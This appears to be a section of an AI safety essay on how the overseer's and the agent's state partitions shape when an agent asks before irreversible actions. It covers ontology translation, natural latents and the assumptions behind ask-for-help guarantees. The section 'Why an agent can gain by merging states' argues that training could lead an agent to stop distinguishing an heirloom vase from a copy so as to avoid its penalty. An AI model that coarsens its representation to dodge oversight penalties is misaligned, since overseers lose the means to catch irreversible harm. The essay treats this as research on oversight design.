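Let the overseer use a partition $O$ of the microstates and the agent a partition $A$. For a microstate $m$, write $o(m)$ for the overseer's class and $a(m)$ for the agent's. If $A$ is finer than $O$ or equal to it, each of the agent's classes lies inside exactly one of the overseer's, so there is a map $f$ with

$$o(m) = f(a(m)) \quad \text{for every } m.$$

The overseer wants to know whether the agent can get back to the class $C$ that contains the baseline. Among the agent's own states, this class corresponds to $f^{-1}(C)$, the set of all states that $f$ sends to $C$. The agent can therefore calculate $R(x; f^{-1}(C))$ with the usual formula. It plans with its own states and uses $f$ only to test whether it has reached $C$.

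For example, suppose the agent distinguishes four states: a dusty original vase, a clean original, a replacement and a broken vase. It can wipe off the dust but can't put it back, so wiping is irreversible under its own division of states. The overseer doesn't care about dust and distinguishes only "original", "replacement" and "broken". The map from the agent's states to the overseer's therefore sends both the dusty and the clean original to "original". An agent using this map judges wiping reversible and breakage irreversible, as the overseer does. The map's four entries contain the overseer's whole judgement that dust doesn't matter but replacing the original does.

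Now suppose the agent's states leave out which vase is which. Let $m_1$ be a room with the original and $m_2$ the same room with a replacement, so that $a(m_1) = a(m_2)$ but $o(m_1) \neq o(m_2)$. Any function $g$ of the agent's states gives

$$g(a(m_1)) = g(a(m_2)),$$

so it is wrong about at least one of the two rooms. This holds however complicated $g$ is, and more training can't help unless it changes the agent's states.

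Giving the agent probabilities doesn't help either. If the overseer tells the agent that one vase in twenty is an heirloom, the state "vase on table" means a 5 per cent chance of "heirloom". The agent is in this state both before and after it swaps the heirloom for a copy, so it assigns the same probability both times and detects no change.

The overseer can get around this in two ways. One is to attach a rule to the action, such as "ask before replacing any vase". The agent will then ask about the heirloom, but also about every supermarket vase, and the overseer must again write a list of things to ask about. The other is to give the agent a memory, so that a vase it took from a padded case counts as different from one it took from a shop's box. This makes $A$ finer, but works only if the agent saw where the vase came from.

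### Four actions and the requests they produce

An agent that asks for help only before actions it judges irreversible can fail to ask when it should, or ask needlessly. Which mistakes it can make depends on how its partition of states, $A$, differs from the overseer's, $O$. Under the return-based definition, merging states can only make an action look more reversible. An agent with coarser states than the overseer's can therefore miss a needed request but never makes a needless one. An agent with finer states and no map between the two partitions can make needless requests but never misses a needed one. If neither partition is coarser than the other, the agent can make both mistakes.

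The table applies this to four actions. The overseer's states record which vase is on the table, the contents of each file and of the agent's outbox, and what other people know. They leave out the arrangement of the air and the date on which somebody last saved each file. Three agents have different partitions, and none of them has a map:

- The coarse agent uses the overseer's states but leaves out which vase is which and what other people know.
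- The fine agent uses the overseer's states and adds the arrangement of the air and the date on each file.
- The mixed agent uses the overseer's states, leaves out which vase is which, and adds the arrangement of the air.

The table uses return-based verdicts without discounting, with the starting state as the baseline. It also assumes that each action changes only the thing it names and whatever that change directly affects, and that the air stays still until something stirs it.

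| Action | Overseer's verdict | Coarse agent | Fine agent | Mixed agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap an heirloom for a copy and throw the heirloom away | Irreversible | Missed request | Correct request | Missed request |
| Stir the air | Reversible | Correct silence | Needless request | Needless request |
| Delete a file that has a backup | Reversible | Correct silence | Needless request | Correct silence |
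| Reveal a secret by email | Irreversible | Missed request | Correct request | Correct request |

The coarse agent doesn't ask about the email because it can delete the message from its outbox, and its states record nothing else about the email. The fine agent asks about the file because a restored copy would have a new date, which makes it a different state.

The fine agent would do worse in a real room than it does in the table. The air is never still, so the agent would ask before every action. Its request about the heirloom would look like all its others, and a tired overseer might approve it without reading it.

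A map from $A$ to $O$ would correct every entry in the fine agent's column. It would also stop the mixed agent's requests about the air, but it couldn't produce the missing request about the heirloom.

An overseer can find needless requests more easily than missed ones, because a missed request produces no message to reply to. When the overseer answers a needless request with "that doesn't matter", the agent also learns which of its states the overseer treats as the same. This is a reason to start with states that are too fine and merge them as the overseer answers, as long as the agent can generalize from a few answers to the enormous number of states it distinguishes.

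Even when the agent is right to ask for approval, it must describe the action in terms the overseer understands. If it can describe the action only as a change in its internal variables, the overseer can't tell whether to approve.

### Why an agent can gain by merging states

So far the agent's partition has been fixed. If training can change it, and the agent's score includes a penalty for actions that are irreversible under its own partition, merging states can raise the score.

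Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room by a fast route that breaks the heirloom, after accounting for the time it takes to replace it with a copy. A careful route earns 7. The robot also incurs the undiscounted return-based penalty, multiplied by $\beta = 20$. If the robot's states separate the heirloom from the copy, the fast route scores $10 - 20 = -10$, so the careful route is better. If its states merge the two vases, the fast route incurs no penalty and scores 10. Training can therefore raise a careless robot's score to 7 by making it careful, or to 10 by making it unable to tell the vases apart.

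This can happen even if the robot doesn't intend to deceive. Training keeps changes that raise the robot's score, whether they alter its representation or its behaviour. The same applies to an agent that loses points for each question it asks.

Training an agent to predict accurately would teach it to distinguish states when treating them as the same causes wrong predictions, as with a locked door with a key and a locked door without one. It would not teach the agent to distinguish an heirloom from a copy that behaves just like it. The distinctions most at risk are therefore those that matter to people but make no difference to the agent's predictions.

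Under relative reachability, an agent could instead reduce its penalty by splitting states, for instance by distinguishing eight colours of replacement vase.

This argument follows from the formulas, not from an observed case. A designer can remove the incentive by computing the penalty over states that the agent's score can't influence, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife by training the encoder before the agent learned its task. But an agent that keeps improving its view of the world will eventually plan in terms that a frozen set of states lacks, and someone will have to translate between the two.

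### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

AI alignment researchers use the term "ontology identification problem" for the general task of finding what in an agent's learned model corresponds to the things people had in mind. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed an early method for a closely related problem. An agent has a utility function $U$ defined on the states of an old ontology, $O_0$, and then finds that a new ontology, $O_1$, describes the world better. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms.

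The method looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. Each new state then gets the utility of the old state that $\phi$ assigns to it. The map can also assign each new state a probability distribution over old states instead of a single old state.

To find $\phi$, a program also looks for a map in the other direction and adjusts both together. It translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts what an action will do, and translates the result back. The maps are good if this gives nearly the same prediction as using the new ontology directly, and if the reverse test, from an old state through the new ontology, works equally well. The two ontologies must also give matching predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. The program measures differences between predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is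 from another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the cells next to the ends with their old counterparts. It matched the new middle cell with each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

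An overseer could translate a test for irreversibility in the same way, but the result may no longer be a yes or no. If the old baseline was the second cell from the left, reaching the new middle cell counts as about half a return to it, and the overseer has to decide whether that is enough.

The method also has a more basic difficulty with heirlooms, because it requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on how anyone has labelled the states. Suppose the grandmother's vase and a copy stand side by side on a shelf. They look the same and break equally easily, and the agent can swap them or break either one. If we exchange the names of the two vases, every prediction stays the same. So for any map that sends the grandmother's vase to itself, another map scores equally well and sends it to the copy. The program cannot distinguish between these maps by score,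 and the second protects the wrong vase, so somebody has to specify which vase is the grandmother's.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies. He also considered defining goals over what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions don't change when its ontology does. Turner later proposed something similar. But de Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory, because people care about the world and any signal the agent receives is only a stand-in for it.

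In the discussion below *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, one commenter thought the problem was exaggerated because every change of ontology comes with a translation, so concepts like "cat" and "vase" keep their meaning. Another participant gave an example from law that suggests otherwise. People once defined land ownership by an area on the ground and took it to extend upwards without limit. Nobody needed to set a limit until aircraft could fly over a farm. The old concept was then no help in setting one, and people revised it to suit other things they valued.

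The same participant suggested that an agent could generally do this by rebuilding its concepts to serve its deeper values. Turner liked the idea but didn't see how it would work, since the deeper values also seem undefined during such a crisis. An overseer who relies on this method would also have to give the agent those values first.

### Natural latents

More recently, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) studied which concepts are certain to survive translation. In *Natural Latents*, they consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities in an agent's model that it doesn't observe directly. For example, the temperature of a gas is a latent variable in a model of how its molecules move.

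Take two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent variable $K$ in the overseer's model and a latent variable $\Lambda$ in the agent's. The result needs two properties:

- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: either observation is enough to work out $K$, so $K = g_1(X_1) = g_2(X_2)$ for some functions $g_1$ and $g_2$.

If $\Lambda$ has the first property and $K$ the second, then $\Lambda$ determines $K$. The observations are independent given $\Lambda$, so $g_1(X_1)$ and $g_2(X_2)$ are also independent given $\Lambda$. But they are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself is constant. So $K$ has a single value for each value of $\Lambda$, which gives a map from the agent's variable to the overseer's.

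Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that no other variable that mediates has this guarantee. This is because the other agent may use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, since each trivially mediates. A concept that follows from every permitted latent variable must therefore follow from each observation alone.

To apply this to the vase, let $X_1$ be an image of the room at noon and $X_2$ an image at one o'clock, on a day when nobody touches anything. Each image shows whether the vase is whole, so an agent whose model accounts for everything the two images have in common must have a variable that reveals the vase's condition, whatever else its ontology contains. The agent doesn't need to include the arrangement of the air at noon, because it hardly affects the image an hour later. Wentworth and Lorell generalize this example to a system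 in which some features persist while others mix, and they expect the persistent features to form a natural latent.

This is encouraging because it would separate vases from air without relying on anyone's values. It can also distinguish the heirloom from a copy if the heirloom has a maker's mark visible in both images. Without a visible mark, an agent can predict both images perfectly without representing the difference, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will distinguish the two vases. The same problem applies to the bath water from the previous thought experiment, because its history isn't visible.

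The conditions are also hard to meet. Natural latents don't always exist, and the interesting ones usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. The two agents have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$, so they must already share a small part of their ontology. The theorem proves only that a map exists, and the agents still have to find out which of their words or variables refer to which natural latents.

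The theorem has an approximate version, with errors expressed in bits of entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has mostly heads. The two batches nearly always agree, so redundancy holds with an error of about 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

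A bound of this size doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve rare distinctions. If one vase in a thousand is an heirloom, there are only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether a given vase is one. An agent that ignores heirlooms completely would satisfy a bound ten times as large. An overseer who cares about rare cases therefore needs a much tighter approximation than one who cares about coins.

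Some evidence suggests that agents and people share concepts in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept, and that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found stable categories inside BERT and ELMo, two older language models. Some corresponded to human categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, went beyond the labels that people had given the data. Extra categories do little harm if the overseer can supply a map. These results are less informative about the case that matters more here, in which a model lacks a distinction that people make.

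### What guarantees for agents that ask for help assume

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations doesn't need a test for irreversibility, but theorems about such agents still depend on some notion of when two situations are the same or similar.

The simplest rule treats two states as the same only if they are identical. Plaut and colleagues report that two guarantees from 2019, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, assume a finite number of states. Both put an upper limit on the agent's regret, or how far its results fall short of a reference policy's, and that limit grows in proportion to the number of states. If a designer splits every state into eight, the guarantee becomes eight times weaker, although nothing in the world has changed.

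Plaut and colleagues replace identity with distance. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, a situation $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in it, and $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe at time $t$. They assume that for some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

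If two situations are close together, an action the mentor would take in one is almost as safe in the other. When the agent is considering an action, it asks the mentor for help if the nearest situation in which the mentor took that action is too far away.

Suppose a mentor throws out a chipped copy of a vase but keeps a chipped heirloom vase. Throwing out the heirloom would certainly cause irreparable harm and keeping it would be safe, so the left side of the inequality is 1. The distance between the two vases must then be at least $1/L$. If the agent represents both vases with the same numbers, no value of $L$ satisfies the assumption, and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the distance is 0.01, $L$ must be at least 100, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to $L$.

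Plaut and colleagues note that the agent doesn't have to know $L$ or how the numbers represent the situation, as long as a suitable representation exists. They suggest that a detector for unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances. But if the detector doesn't flag the heirloom as unusual, the agent won't ask about it, even if a better representation would set it apart.

Adding more detail to be safe also makes the limit on regret shrink more slowly. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the limit shrinks with time $T$ as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. Halving this factor takes 8 times as long when $n = 1$ and about two million times as long when $n = 10$. An overseer therefore can't simply describe everything and let the agent work out what matters.

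The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers its entire history of actions, observations and rewards, and uses neither a list of states nor a distance. It assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It then takes the most probable models, until together they account for more than a fixed fraction of the total probability, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If every policy has a worst case of zero reward, the agent lets a mentor decide. Otherwise, it does so with a probability that depends on how much better the mentor might do. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

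The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For an event $E$, consider a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can count against this model in comparison with the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking it into account and avoids $E$. If $w_E$ is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

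$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even know what $E$ is. This proposal comes closest in this literature to freeing the overseer from writing criteria in terms the agent may not share. The agent has no formula for irreversibility and is simply reluctant to do what has never been done.

The value of $w_E$ depends on how the agent describes the world, because an agent usually gives less initial probability to models that are complicated to state in its own language. If $w_E$ is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. If $w_E$ is a billionth, $\beta$ has to be within a hundred-billionth of 1. Events that are simple for people but complicated for the agent therefore need far more pessimism, and no single $\beta$ covers every event.

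Clocks cause needless requests for the mentor's help here too. Reaching the thousandth step is an event that has never happened before, and no action avoids it, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid unprecedented events has to let its mentor take that step. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that the agent requires an impractical amount of computation unless its set of models is very simple.

The result covers only events that someone could in principle determine from the agent's history. If the mentor has often replaced vases, replacing one has a precedent. "Replacing the heirloom" is a separate event only if something in the history, such as a mark in an old image, shows which vase is the heirloom. Otherwise the agent can be careful with the heirloom only by being just as careful with every other vase.
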